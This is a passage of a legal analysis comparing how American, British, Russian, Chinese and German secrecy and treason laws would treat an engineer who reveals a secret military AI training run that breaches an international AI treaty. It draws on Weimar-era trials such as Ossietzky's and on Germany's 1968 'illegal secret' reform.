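Britain's Treason Act 1351 still makes it a crime to adhere to the king's enemies, but like its American counterpart it has little application in peacetime. British prosecutors have not used it since just after the Second World War. An engineer at a defence laboratory would more likely be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act 1989. Under section 2, a Crown servant or government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure about defence without lawful authority. A disclosure counts as damaging if it endangers British interests abroad, as exposing a treaty breach very probably would. The maximum sentence is two years. For members of the intelligence services, who fall under section 1, prosecutors need not prove damage.

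David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper and said that he was exposing wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the sections under which he was charged allow no public interest defence. The judges found this compatible with freedom of expression because the ban on disclosure was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to certain officials, or sought permission to disclose and asked a court to review a refusal. A jury convicted him, and he received six months in prison. The Lords did not rule on section 2, but its text contains no public interest defence either.

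The reasoning in *Shayler* depends on the official routes for disclosure working. A ministry that ordered a secret breach of a treaty is unlikely to authorise an engineer to reveal it, and judges reviewing the refusal would be reluctant to rule on foreign relations, as British judges were in Al-Haq's case. Being a member of parliament does not make someone an authorised recipient. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive such concerns, but the National Security Act 2023 created neither.

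That Act did make reporting abroad riskier. Under section 1, disclosing protected information carries up to life in prison if the person knows, or ought to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and if there is a link to a foreign power. In *Chandler v DPP* (1962), which involved protesters at an air base, the Lords refused under an older statute to let defendants argue that the government's defence policy was against the country's interests. A judge who followed that approach would not let the engineer argue that keeping the treaty was the real national interest.

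The Act's definition of a foreign power covers governments and their agencies but not international organisations, which helps an engineer who reports only to the treaty body. But the required link to a foreign power also exists if the engineer intends to benefit one, and a prosecutor could argue that the engineer told the treaty body in order to inform its member states. The engineer would do better to have a record of asking for an inspection than of wanting to help a particular country.

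### Russia and China

Under Article 275 of Russia's criminal code, treason does not require a war or an enemy. A Russian citizen commits it by passing a state secret learnt through work to a foreign state, an international or foreign organisation, or their representatives. The legislature added international organisations in 2012 and raised the maximum penalty from twenty years to life in 2023. The minimum is twelve years. Read literally, the article would make a report to the treaty body treason even though Russia had helped to set that body up. The engineer's lawyer could cite the constitution's priority for treaties over statutes, but would need a treaty clause that permitted the report.

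Russian courts apply the article harshly. In 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Ivan Safronov, a former defence journalist, to 22 years in prison for allegedly passing military secrets to foreigners. He said his information came from open sources. A leak to a Russian newspaper could instead fall under Article 283, which covers disclosure of state secrets that does not amount to treason and carries up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

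China's closest equivalent to treason is the crime of colluding with a foreign state to harm China's sovereignty or security. A prosecutor would more likely use Article 111 of the criminal law, which covers anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or individual outside its borders. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, but it can be life in especially serious cases, and Article 113 permits the death penalty where the harm is especially grave.

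Because Article 111 covers "intelligence", it can apply to information that nobody has marked secret. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2001 that the term includes matters that concern national security and interests and are not yet public. In 2005 a court in Hunan sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years for emailing a US website a summary of official instructions to the press. An engineer who sent the treaty body evidence of a secret training run would be disclosing far more sensitive information.

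### The four recipients compared

The table shows the most likely charge and its maximum penalty in peacetime, assuming the run is classified and the engineer has no special permission to report it.

| Recipient | United States | Britain | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic channel | Lawful if the recipient may receive classified material | Lawful if official duty or authorisation covers it; otherwise two years | Lawful only to officials cleared for the secret; otherwise up to seven years | Lawful only to officials cleared for the secret; otherwise up to seven years |
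| Treaty body | Ten years; possibly life | Two years; life if the engineer meant to benefit a foreign power | Treason: life | Supplying secrets abroad: life or death |
| Press | Ten years | Two years | Seven years; life for treason if the outlet is foreign | Seven years; life or death if the outlet is outside the country |
| Another party's government | Life or death | Life | Treason: life | Supplying secrets abroad or espionage: life or death |

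Actual sentences are often much lower than the maximum, as Shayler's was. Still, an engineer in Russia or China gains little legally by reporting to the treaty body instead of a rival government. In Britain, that choice could reduce the maximum sentence from life to two years.

### Reports the law allows

Title 5 of the US Code bars federal agencies from retaliating against an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If an executive order requires the information to be kept secret, the employee cannot make it public but can report it to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower complaints, and in some cases to Congress.

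U.S. law can protect federal employees who disclose unclassified information to the public. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) therefore overstates when it calls protection for public disclosures unprecedented in the United States. However, the air marshal's information was sensitive but not classified, so the case would not help an engineer who disclosed a classified training run.

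Intelligence staff fall under separate rules, which let them take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. This process stalled in 2019 over a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it only after a public dispute. If the president had approved the training run, the engineer could meet the same obstacle.

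The engineer in the example works at a government-funded laboratory, and so may be a contractor's employee. A separate statute protects employees of defence contractors who report a violation of law related to a defence contract to an inspector general or a member of Congress. The statute does not make it lawful to send every secret to every member of Congress, so the engineer should ask an inspector general how to transmit the evidence before sending any.

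Laws written for private AI workers would add little protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff of frontier AI companies. It shields workers who report lawbreaking to the government or inside their company. It might bind a contractor in California, but the state could hardly enforce it against the federal ministry behind the run.

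California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by protecting certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks even if the developer has broken no other law. Ganz and Koch note that the risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and must arise in one of several listed ways. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run just above a treaty limit of 10²⁴ would be about a hundred times too small to bring its developer under the law. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the engineer would have to show that the run was unlawful.

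According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even without proof of a legal violation. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. But it would protect only reports made to government officials or within the company, not those made to the media or watchdog groups. Presumably, it would not protect reports to a treaty body either.

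These laws mainly protect a worker's job. They do not authorise anyone to disclose classified information, so an engineer who kept their job under SB 53 could still be guilty under the Espionage Act. Federal trade-secret law does grant immunity from prosecution, but that immunity would not excuse a secrecy offence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it applies to confidential reports to American officials or to a lawyer, made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

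### Is a treaty a "law"?

Suppose the United States has ratified the AI treaty but Congress has passed no implementing law, and a government engineer tells an inspector general about the run. No court seems to have considered whether this counts as reporting a violation of "any law". A breach of a self-executing treaty should count. If the treaty is not self-executing, the agency would cite *Medellín* to argue that the engineer had reported only a broken promise to other countries. It could add that in *MacLean* the Supreme Court read "law" elsewhere in the same statute to mean an Act of Congress.

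The engineer has a fairly good answer, because the statute protects a reasonable belief even if it turns out to be wrong. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee shares the engineer's view on this question, which makes the belief hard to dismiss as unreasonable. The Defense Department also has a standing directive that its activities must comply with arms control agreements. If it applied that directive to the AI treaty, the run might violate a "rule" whatever the treaty's status. A careful engineer would also report an abuse of authority or a danger to public safety, since neither depends on the treaty.

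California's statute is narrower. Section 1102.5 refers to violations of a state or federal "statute" and of rules or regulations, so breaching a treaty with no implementing law probably does not qualify. British employment law is broader on its face, since it protects reports that someone has failed to comply with "any legal obligation", and a treaty in force is a legal obligation of the state. But that protection does not apply if the disclosure is itself an offence, as it usually would be under the Official Secrets Act.

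## Germany, 1922 to 1931: convicted for exposing treaty breaches

The closest historical test of the compliance argument took place in Germany between the world wars. In 1919 Germany ratified the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army to 100,000 men and banned an air force and paramilitary organisations. The army, the Reichswehr, soon began to evade these limits, sometimes with the government's knowledge and sometimes without it. Prosecutors charged journalists with treason for reporting these breaches, and some defendants replied that they had only held Germany to its own law.

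Prosecutors used two laws older than the republic. Section 92 of the criminal code punished anyone who published news they knew had to stay secret from another government for "the good of the Reich" (the German state). The Espionage Act of 1914 protected military secrets. Penalties ranged from six months in a fortress, which political offenders saw as honourable custody, to fifteen years of penal servitude. The supreme court in Leipzig, the Reichsgericht, heard the most important cases.

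### Four trials

Felix Fechenbach had been secretary to Kurt Eisner, the socialist who led Bavaria after the 1918 revolution. He passed information about illegal paramilitary groups to the foreign press and to the Berlin office of a London news agency. The Munich People's Court, a special Bavarian court, tried him in October 1922. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, recounts that the judge called a conservative historian as an expert, expecting him to condemn the reports, but the historian found that some of them had helped Germany by exposing groups that wanted to separate Bavaria from Germany with French support. The judge convicted Fechenbach anyway. Bavaria later pardoned him under pressure from the national government, but tied the pardon to one for Adolf Hitler.

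In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. About two weeks later Walter Oehme told the subscribers of a news service, some of them abroad, that nationalist groups were recruiting and that some army commands were making preparations without the government's knowledge. He then reported a secret meeting at which the chancellor, the defence minister, the head of the army and the leaders of Prussia discussed a self-defence force on the eastern border. The Leipzig court tried him in closed session and declared all his reports untrue. That finding is hard to trust because the defence minister and Prussia's interior minister had made a secret agreement on border defence that same January, and the ministries that advised the court wanted to keep their cooperation confidential.

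The case against Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob began after eighty soldiers drowned in March 1925 while trying to cross the river Weser on a pontoon ferry during an exercise. Jacob wrote in *Das Andere Deutschland*, a pacifist newspaper that Küster edited, that many of the dead were temporary volunteers whom the army used to get around the limit of 100,000 men. Prosecutors held the case back while Germany negotiated the Locarno treaties with its former enemies, and a new chief prosecutor revived it at the end of 1926. In 1928 the court found that the claims were false but that both men had believed them.

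The best-known trial concerned a March 1929 article in *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky. In it, Walter Kreiser described how officials used public money to support aircraft firms with disguised military tasks. According to *Aus der Chronik des Nobelpreises für Carl von Ossietzky* (Walter, 1969), a memoir by one of Ossietzky's former colleagues, readers could infer that ministries were secretly building military aircraft and sending them to the Soviet Union for testing. Kreiser also identified two disguised flying units with thirty to forty aircraft each. This time the court accepted that the article was accurate.

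| Defendant | Year | Convicted of | Sentence | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fechenbach | 1922 | Treason | Five years for the reports on paramilitary groups; eleven in total, because he had also leaked documents on German war guilt | A little over two years |
| Oehme | 1923 | Attempted treason and attempted betrayal of military secrets | One year in prison | Unclear |
| Küster and Jacob | 1928 | Attempted treason | Nine months each in a fortress | None, because of an amnesty |
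| Ossietzky | 1931 | Betrayal of military secrets | Eighteen months in prison | Seven and a half months, until an amnesty |
| Kreiser | 1931 | Betrayal of military secrets | Eighteen months in prison | None, because he fled to France |

Accuracy did not help the defendants. In Oehme's case the court held that the truth of a report affected only the sentence, and it punished the accurate article of 1929 twice as severely as the false ones of 1925. An engineer with first-hand knowledge of a secret training run would be in Ossietzky's position, not Jacob's.

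Ossietzky could have fled too. Walter recounts that Ossietzky expected the right-wing press to rejoice that he had run to the enemy if he left, and that he thought he would be more of a nuisance to the authorities as a prisoner. The Nazis arrested him again in February 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1936 and died in 1938 from the effects of his detention.

### How the court answered the compliance argument

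The Leipzig court worked out its doctrine in Oehme's case and repeated it, often word for word, when it convicted Küster and Jacob. The 1928 judgment appears in the Reichsgericht's *Landesverratsvorschriften und Vertrag von Versailles* (1929). Defence lawyers had argued that the treaty was part of German law, so pointing out a breach could never be treason.

The court accepted that the treaty was German law. A statute of July 1919 had made it so, and the constitution even gave it priority over its own conflicting provisions. But the court found nothing in the treaty that repealed or narrowed the law of treason. It reasoned that a state's right to protect its secrets is part of its right of self-defence, which no state can give up. It also noted that a 1926 agreement between Germany and the occupying powers had expressly left the rules on treason and espionage in force.

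The defendants also relied on Article 4 of the constitution, which made the generally recognised rules of international law binding in Germany, including the rule that states must keep their treaties in good faith. The court replied that this rule binds only the states that made the treaty, not their citizens. It knew of no rule that entitled a citizen to tell a foreign government about illegal conditions that had to stay secret for the good of the country. In a ruling of April 1929, printed as *Spionagegesetz* (1931), the court added that the treaty does not affect what must stay secret in the interest of national defence.

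Freedom of speech was no defence either, because the constitution protected it only within the limits of general laws such as the criminal code. When the defence appealed to natural law, the court answered that natural law includes the loyalty every citizen owes his country and people.

The Reichsgericht derived the rest of its doctrine from that duty of loyalty. It held that the good of his own state is a citizen's highest commandment, and that the interests of a foreign country do not count against it. Anyone who wanted the law enforced had to turn to the responsible authorities at home and never denounce the state to foreign governments. The court also rejected the argument that exposing illegality can only benefit a state because the state's good lies in carrying out its own laws. It reasoned that if the good of the state is the supreme law, judges must decide in each case which interest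 deserves more protection.

The argument is weakest where it moves from loyalty to secrecy. If a treaty binds only states, the journalists had no duty under it to report anything, but it does not follow that their reports harmed Germany, which might have been better off if its army had obeyed the treaty. The court depended largely on the government for the claim of harm. An 1884 ruling had made the good of the Reich a question of fact, and Tscheu explains that the judges relied on the Foreign Office to answer it, while the Defence Ministry advised on whether the reports were true. A court that used this method in the engineer's case would ask the state that broke the treaty whether exposing the breach had hurt the country.

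The rule about domestic authorities was also hard to follow in practice. The court criticised Küster and Jacob for publishing without first informing the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the Defence Ministry never responded to such reports. According to the ministry's minutes, Defence Minister Wilhelm Groener confirmed that the ministry and the troops had worked against each other in the mid-1920s, so nobody knew where to send a complaint. The court considered this irrelevant because neither man had tried. An engineer facing similar judges would be wise to report to domestic authorities first, even with little hope of success.

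The court conceded at the start of its judgment that Versailles had entered German law. For the engineer, this is the most discouraging part, because the treaty had entered German law much further than an unimplemented treaty enters British law, and that still did not protect the people who exposed its breach. Some lawyers of the time thought the court was wrong. Walther Schücking, later the first German judge at the Permanent Court of International Justice, argued in an opinion for the 1928 trial that the treaty took precedence over German criminal law.

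### The chief prosecutor's doubts

Ludwig Ebermayer, the national chief prosecutor until 1926, had at first wanted to prosecute far fewer of these disclosures. In April 1922 he gave an opinion in a case about hidden arms depots that breached the treaty. He argued that news counts as secret only if disclosing it risks serious complications abroad. Disclosing a depot that officials had failed to find carried little such risk, he reasoned, because the government could show what it had done to disarm. The Allies might use the depot as a pretext to cause trouble, but he thought this would be an abuse of their power and probably rare. He believed Germany's real interest was to fulfil the treaty as completely as possible and to admit where it had not yet succeeded.

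He concluded that revealing a depot was not in itself treason, and that prosecuting someone for it would do far more damage because it would suggest that the government had something to hide. The Munich judge in Fechenbach's case quoted part of this opinion but changed its meaning, so that press reports of illegal rearmament were treason under all circumstances.

Ebermayer's opinion would not have protected the engineer, because he still considered it a crime to reveal that the German authorities favoured or tolerated a breach. He was writing for a government that was trying to comply, or at least said it was. His opinion helps someone who exposes a rogue officer's weapons store, but the engineer would be exposing a training run that the defence ministry had ordered.

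Ebermayer's narrower view also did not last through the occupation of the Ruhr. In 1923 he prosecuted Oehme in person. The court then held that even a report that the government was fighting the nationalists could do harm, since a powerless government would not reassure foreign powers. Ebermayer returned to his narrower view in a 1925 legal commentary.

His warning about prosecutions proved right in 1931. After the *Weltbühne* verdict, the New York Evening Post wrote that the court had "effectively confirmed the accusation" that German civil aviation served to get around the treaty. A disarmament conference was due to open in Geneva a few months later. The Foreign Office had tried to stall the trial and wanted a conviction for attempted treason only. When criticism came from abroad, it claimed that the court had convicted only on that charge, although the sentences the court imposed showed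 otherwise.

A government with a covert AI programme would face the same difficulty. Charging the engineer with revealing a secret training run would help confirm to the other parties that the run took place. The government might prefer to dismiss the engineer quietly or bring a charge that did not depend on the report being true.

### The request for a retrial

In the early 1990s Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, asked the German courts to reopen his case. A Berlin court refused, and she appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. Its decision, BGH (1992), records a more developed version of the compliance argument. Her lawyers again cited Article 4 of the Weimar constitution and the rule that states must keep their treaties. They argued that the law could not protect as a secret a systematic breach of the treaty promoted by the military authorities.

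The lawyers also argued from ordinary criminal law. Two German regulations of 13 July 1926 had made it a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison, to build aircraft for military purposes or to give military flight training that the treaty did not allow. On this account, Ossietzky had exposed conduct that was a crime under German law as well as a breach of the treaty, and his sentence was six times the maximum for that conduct. The lawyers said that the judges of 1931 knew about the regulations but did not mention them in their written judgment, and they accused the judges of deliberately perverting the law.

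The Federal Court of Justice refused a retrial on procedural grounds. German law allows one if there are new facts or evidence, or if a judge committed a crime in handling the case, but not for a mistake of law, however serious. Ossietzky-Palm accused the judges of such a crime too late, because she had not included the accusation in her original application. The court said it was therefore barred from examining the old case law on journalists and treason, so it did not decide whether that case law was right.

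The BGH did say that the accusation would have failed in any case. It considered the view that an act could be a crime and still be a protected secret "not completely untenable" by the legal standards of 1931. This remark concerned whether the judges had knowingly misapplied the law, which is a much easier test for them to pass than whether they had applied it correctly. The BGH acknowledged that two prominent scholars of the period, Hermann Kantorowicz and Gustav Radbruch, had taken the opposite view.

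The decision also mentions a defence lawyer's notes of the reasons the judges gave orally in 1931. According to these notes, the judges thought the army command could feel obliged to build an air force for the country's defence, even against the law. They accepted necessity as an excuse for breaking the rules but did not excuse the journalists who revealed the breach.

Ossietzky-Palm had also tried to prove that the article contained no secrets. Walter makes the same claim, because a parliamentary committee had discussed the matter in 1928 and printed its minutes. But the 1931 judges had based the conviction on details missing from the minutes, such as the number of aircraft and their occasional use abroad. Two historians told the court in the 1990s that the French military already knew much about German rearmament, but they could not show that it knew those details. The French intelligence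 report closest in date to the article was dated six days after it.

Here too, the engineer would be safer reporting only that the run took place than also describing the model. Even that might not be enough protection, since the 1931 court also counted revealing what one of the flying units really was as a betrayal.

The decision angered many Germans. Tscheu (2024), in *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*, quotes Ossietzky-Palm's complaint that the judges had demanded further facts "formalistically", without human or historical understanding. The court had stressed in a press release that it could not rule on the old doctrine, but her supporters still accused it of siding with the judges of 1931.

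### Convictions, officials and newspapers

Tscheu corrects several parts of the view, common among historians, that these trials were the work of reactionary judges who hated the republic. The Leipzig court convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases during the republic, and most of those defendants had communist ties. That count leaves out Fechenbach, whom a Bavarian court convicted, and any cases that ended in regional courts. Critics in the 1920s claimed there were more than 600 treason convictions in a single year. Ebermayer replied that this was roughly the number of pending cases, because prosecutors had to open a file on every complaint, and that only four had ended in conviction.

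Much of the pacifist reporting was also unreliable. Officials complained that most of it was partly wrong, exaggerated or invented, and Tscheu largely agrees. The officials had an interest in saying so, as Oehme's case suggests, but the investigation files in Jacob's case indicate that he relied mainly on hearsay. An insider with documents would avoid that weakness but face a more serious charge.

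The Foreign Office had more influence over the trials than the army for most of the period. In 1925 it had prosecutors suspend all pending cases to avoid disturbing the Locarno negotiations. Later it had investigations dropped, or delayed until the public lost interest or parliament passed another amnesty. According to Defence Ministry records from 1928, no case against a pacifist writer had yet gone to trial against the Foreign Office's wishes.

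The diplomats were not defending the journalists' right to publish. Allied governments already knew about most of the rearmament and tolerated some of it, but German officials feared how press reports would affect voters in France and Belgium. Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann complained in 1927 that a pacifist journal was in effect urging France to keep its troops in the Rhineland while he was negotiating their withdrawal. The Foreign Office lost influence after his death in 1929, and in the *Weltbühne* case the judges preferred the army's assessment to the diplomats'.

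Tscheu concludes that the court mostly followed the policy of republican governments and was not uniformly hostile to the republic. This makes the precedent worse for the engineer, because a modern court would find it harder to dismiss the doctrine as the bias of antidemocratic judges if elected governments broadly agreed that citizens should not expose treaty breaches.

Newspapers that supported the republic often accepted the verdicts. No republican or Social Democratic paper contested Oehme's conviction during the Ruhr occupation, and Georg Bernhard, a leading liberal journalist, praised the judges' efforts to understand political journalism. In 1928 the major dailies described the presiding judge as impartial, and almost all the criticism came from the pacifist press. By then evading Versailles had support across the parties. Küster and Jacob's lawyer, the Social Democrat Paul Levi, told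 the court that nobody in his parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament.

The reaction in 1931 was more critical. Walter describes protests in leading liberal and Social Democratic papers, and the Social Democrats demanded that the government publish the court's reasons. But these papers objected mainly to the secret trial, the threat to press freedom and the bad impression abroad. Few seem to have defended Ossietzky on the ground that Germany ought to keep the treaty. One liberal daily even agreed with Groener that the security of the state was a paramount legal interest. Newspapers are only a rough guide to public opinion, but they suggest that the compliance argument persuaded few people outside the peace movement.

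### Limits of the comparison

The defendants in the four trials were journalists and editors, whereas the engineer would be an insider with a duty of secrecy. Walter Bullerjahn's case is closer in that respect, because he worked at a Berlin factory that was hiding weapons from the Inter-Allied Commission, which inspected German disarmament under the treaty. The Hawera Star's *High Treason* (1925) reported that the Leipzig court sentenced him to fifteen years of penal servitude for selling the factory's secrets to the commission.

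The evidence against Bullerjahn was hearsay. According to the Auckland Star's *German Dreyfus* (1933), a company director had testified in secret that British members of the commission had named him as their source. The court acquitted Bullerjahn after it heard the director in public, but he had already spent six years in prison. Nobody proved that he had told the inspectors anything, so his case does not test the compliance argument. But his original sentence was ten times as long as Ossietzky's, which suggests that the court considered an insider who went to the treaty's inspectors far worse than a journalist who published, though the alleged payment probably also made the sentence harsher.

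Versailles also differed from any likely AI treaty in that the victors imposed it on a defeated country, whose new government accepted it reluctantly. It disarmed Germany while the other European powers kept their weapons, and foreign troops were on German soil for most of the period. The judges in Oehme's case wrote of citizens who lead the enemy into the country, which was a realistic fear in 1923. A state that negotiated an AI treaty, benefited from the restraint of others and remained free to withdraw would find it harder to present the treaty as a foreign burden, so the engineer could more plausibly claim to be defending the country's own decision.

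Still, the reasoning in the 1928 judgment does not depend on how Germany came to accept the treaty. The court could have reasoned the same way about a treaty Germany had proposed, and judges elsewhere could do so today. West German law ruled out this reasoning for arms control in 1968, when it provided that breaches of agreed arms limits are not state secrets if the state hides them from its treaty partners.

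## When a secret is itself illegal

A government that hides a treaty breach uses its secrecy laws to protect conduct it promised other states it would avoid. Some legal systems withdraw part of that protection from such a breach, which German lawyers call an illegal secret. Since 1968, Germany's criminal code has allowed people to publish a hidden breach of an arms limit without committing treason, but privately telling a foreign government about it can still carry the same penalty as treason. The United States and Russia also have rules against using secrecy to cover up illegality, but those rules give less protection to the person who discloses it.

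### From the Pätsch case to the 1968 reform

West Germany at first kept the old practice of charging journalists with treason. In October 1962 police occupied the offices of *Der Spiegel*, a news magazine that had described weaknesses in the West German army, and its publisher spent more than three months in custody. Schmid (1962), a senior judge, wrote that December that he knew of no earlier treason case against the press in which the act was as shameful as people had lately been claiming, and of many in which it was highly honourable. He thought that motive and circumstances might sometimes make such a disclosure lawful.

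In 1963 Werner Pätsch, an employee of the domestic intelligence service, helped expose how the service had evaded the constitution's protection of letters and telephone calls. It had asked Allied agencies, which kept special powers from the occupation, to intercept them. On 8 November 1965 the Federal Court of Justice gave him a suspended sentence of four months for breaching official secrecy, but did not convict him of treason. The judges held that a state secret does not lose its protection merely because it is illegal. Under their ruling, anyone may go straight to the public with a violation of the constitution's core, but an official who discovers a lesser illegality must first try to have it corrected internally. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected Pätsch's complaint against the conviction.

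A month after the judgment, the opposition Social Democrats introduced a bill that would have gone further. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (1965) provided that facts that conflicted with the constitutional order could not be state secrets, and its explanatory notes extended this to every provision of the constitution. The bill had no clause on treaties. The notes refer to the *Spiegel* affair but not to Pätsch, so only the dates suggest that his case influenced the bill.

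A parliamentary committee spent 53 meetings on this bill and a rival government bill. In *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform* (1968), Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues explained that the committee had narrowed the constitutional exception to the "free democratic basic order", meaning principles such as self-government and the rule of law. The committee also added hidden breaches of arms limits, and deliberately did not restrict this clause to nuclear, chemical or bacteriological weapons. Its example was the treaty of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, under which West Germany had accepted limits on its own arms production.

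### Sections 93, 97a and 97b

The rules are now in Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998), whose official English translation includes amendments up to November 2021. Under section 93(1), a fact is a state secret if only a limited number of people have access to it and the state must keep it from a foreign power to prevent a risk of serious detriment to Germany's external security. Official marking alone does not make a fact a state secret. Arndt and colleagues rejected a definition based on marking because courts could not then check whether the secrecy was necessary.

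The committee's majority also removed purely diplomatic secrets from the definition. This could help the engineer, because the most predictable harm from exposing an undeclared training run is that other governments would trust Germany less. The ministry would have to show a serious risk to external security as well. It could probably do so for the model's design or the site's defences, but would find it harder for the fact alone that the run took place.

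Section 93(2) excludes facts that violate arms control agreements from the definition of state secrets "when kept secret from the treaty partners". If the partners know about the deviation, the exclusion does not apply. The committee was thinking of limits that the parties had long outgrown but never formally repealed. It did not discuss a breach known to some partners and hidden from others. A ministry that had told one friendly government about the run might argue that the exclusion does not apply, but the rule's purpose suggests that this argument should fail. The rule was adopted too late to protect Carl von Ossietzky, whose conviction the BGH declined to reopen in 1992.

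Section 97a severely limits the exception. Anyone who communicates an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and thereby creates a risk of serious detriment to external security, faces the penalty for treason, which is at least a year in prison, or life or at least five years in especially serious cases. Abuse of a position of responsibility normally makes a case especially serious, so an insider would risk a heavier sentence than an outsider. Obtaining the secret in order to betray it carries one to ten years, so an engineer who copied files for another government could commit a crime before sending anything.

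Under these provisions, the run is an illegal secret because the state hid it from the other parties, yet section 97a punishes privately telling those parties. According to Arndt and colleagues, the majority wanted public discussion of illegal secrets to be lawful whatever the publisher's motive, but still wanted protection against people who passed them secretly and directly to a foreign power. There is a reasonable democratic case for this distinction, since citizens can judge their government from a newspaper report but may never learn of the advantage a private message gives a foreign government. For arms control, though, the distinction can work badly, because a confidential report might allow the parties to correct a breach with less damage than a front-page story would cause.

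Even under section 97a, the engineer could dispute that the disclosure was dangerous. The committee noted that the same information may be harmless in one country's hands and dangerous in another's. It also accepted that security benefits could offset security harms, so the engineer could argue that exposing the run kept other states in the treaty and left Germany safer. But the committee rejected a proposal by a group of law professors to let courts weigh a disclosure's effect on the public good as a whole, because it thought judges could not assess the political developments it might set off.

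Section 97b deals with people who get the law wrong. Suppose the engineer publishes details of the two-stage run described earlier, in which neither stage alone exceeded the treaty's limit. If a court accepts the ministry's reading of the treaty, there was no breach, and the details may be a genuine state secret. The engineer's mistake is then no defence if any one of three conditions holds:

- the engineer was to blame for the mistake
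- the engineer did not act in order to prevent the supposed violation
- the disclosure was not an appropriate means to that end.

A person must normally seek help from a member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before disclosure counts as an appropriate means. Officials, soldiers and people formally bound to secrecy must also go to a superior first. An engineer with access to classified defence work would probably belong to this group, even if employed by a contractor. According to a summary published by the Bundestag, people in these cases are generally punished, and a mistake is excusable only in exceptional circumstances. Arndt and colleagues expected the person to make all possible enquiries, weigh the gravity of the suspected violation against the danger of disclosing it, and choose the least harmful route.

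A person who is right about the breach can rely on section 93(2) without meeting these conditions. But the engineer cannot know in advance how a court will read the treaty, and so has good reason to follow section 97b anyway. However, the superior may have helped to order the run, and an engineer who reports to that superior could lose access to the evidence before a member of parliament has seen it.

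### Would an AI treaty and its inspectors fit the code?

No court has had to decide whether section 93(2) covers a treaty limiting frontier AI, because no such treaty is in force. Neither the code nor the committee's report settles the question. The English translation refers to "international arms control agreements", but the German text uses a narrower term, *Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, which means limits on armaments.

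It helps the engineer that the run was military and that the committee refused to tie the clause to particular weapons. A court might accept that a cap on training military models limits armaments as much as a cap on missiles does. It would find that harder to accept if the treaty applied equally to a ministry and to a company building a chatbot, because the treaty's main purpose might then be to prevent accidents.

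The treaty in the example also poses a problem because it requires only a declaration, and a judge could reasonably find that a duty to report is not a limit. The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would fit the German wording more easily. Parliament could avoid the argument by stating in the implementing law that section 93(2) applies to the treaty, including its duty to declare.

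The engineer could instead use the other ground in section 93(2) and argue that a ministry violates the free democratic basic order when it defies a ratified treaty. The code lists the executive's subjection to law among Germany's constitutional principles. But the committee chose the phrase "free democratic basic order" over a bill's broader wording, which covered every constitutional provision, so an ordinary treaty breach is unlikely to be enough. The argument would be stronger if the ministry had also deceived parliament about the run.

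The text also leaves open whether the treaty body is a "foreign power". Sections 87 and 100, which deal with sabotage and with plotting a war against Germany, refer to a foreign "government, organisation or institution". Sections 93 to 97a refer only to a foreign power, which suggests that parliament chose to leave organisations out of these sections. "Foreign" is also an awkward description of a body to which Germany would belong.

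If the treaty body passes every report to the parties, a prosecutor could reply with good reason that the body is only a messenger and the rival governments are the real recipients. The committee wrote that a person can betray a secret through a messenger who acts in good faith. The engineer's position would be stronger if the body's rules kept the report with its own inspectors, and weaker if the engineer knew that national delegations would see it. To avoid this risk altogether, the engineer would have to publish the fact first, because it would then hardly be a secret.

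### The four recipients under the German code

The table covers only the treason and state-secret provisions. It assumes that the engineer does not want to harm Germany or benefit a foreign state, and that any disclosure creates a serious risk to external security.

| Recipient | If the run is an illegal secret | If the run is a genuine state secret |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the Bundestag | No offence | No offence |
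| Treaty body | The penalty for treason if the body counts as a foreign power or its intermediary; otherwise no offence | Treason if it counts as a foreign power or its intermediary; otherwise up to ten years |
| Press | No offence | Up to ten years, unless section 97b excuses the mistake |
| Another party's government | The penalty for treason | Treason |

Members of parliament are a safer domestic channel in Germany than in Britain. Arndt and colleagues explain that a member of the Bundestag is not an unauthorised recipient under these provisions, so giving one a state secret is not an illegal disclosure. The constitution also protects members for what they say in parliament and its committees. A member could therefore raise the run without relying on the engineer's reading of the treaty.

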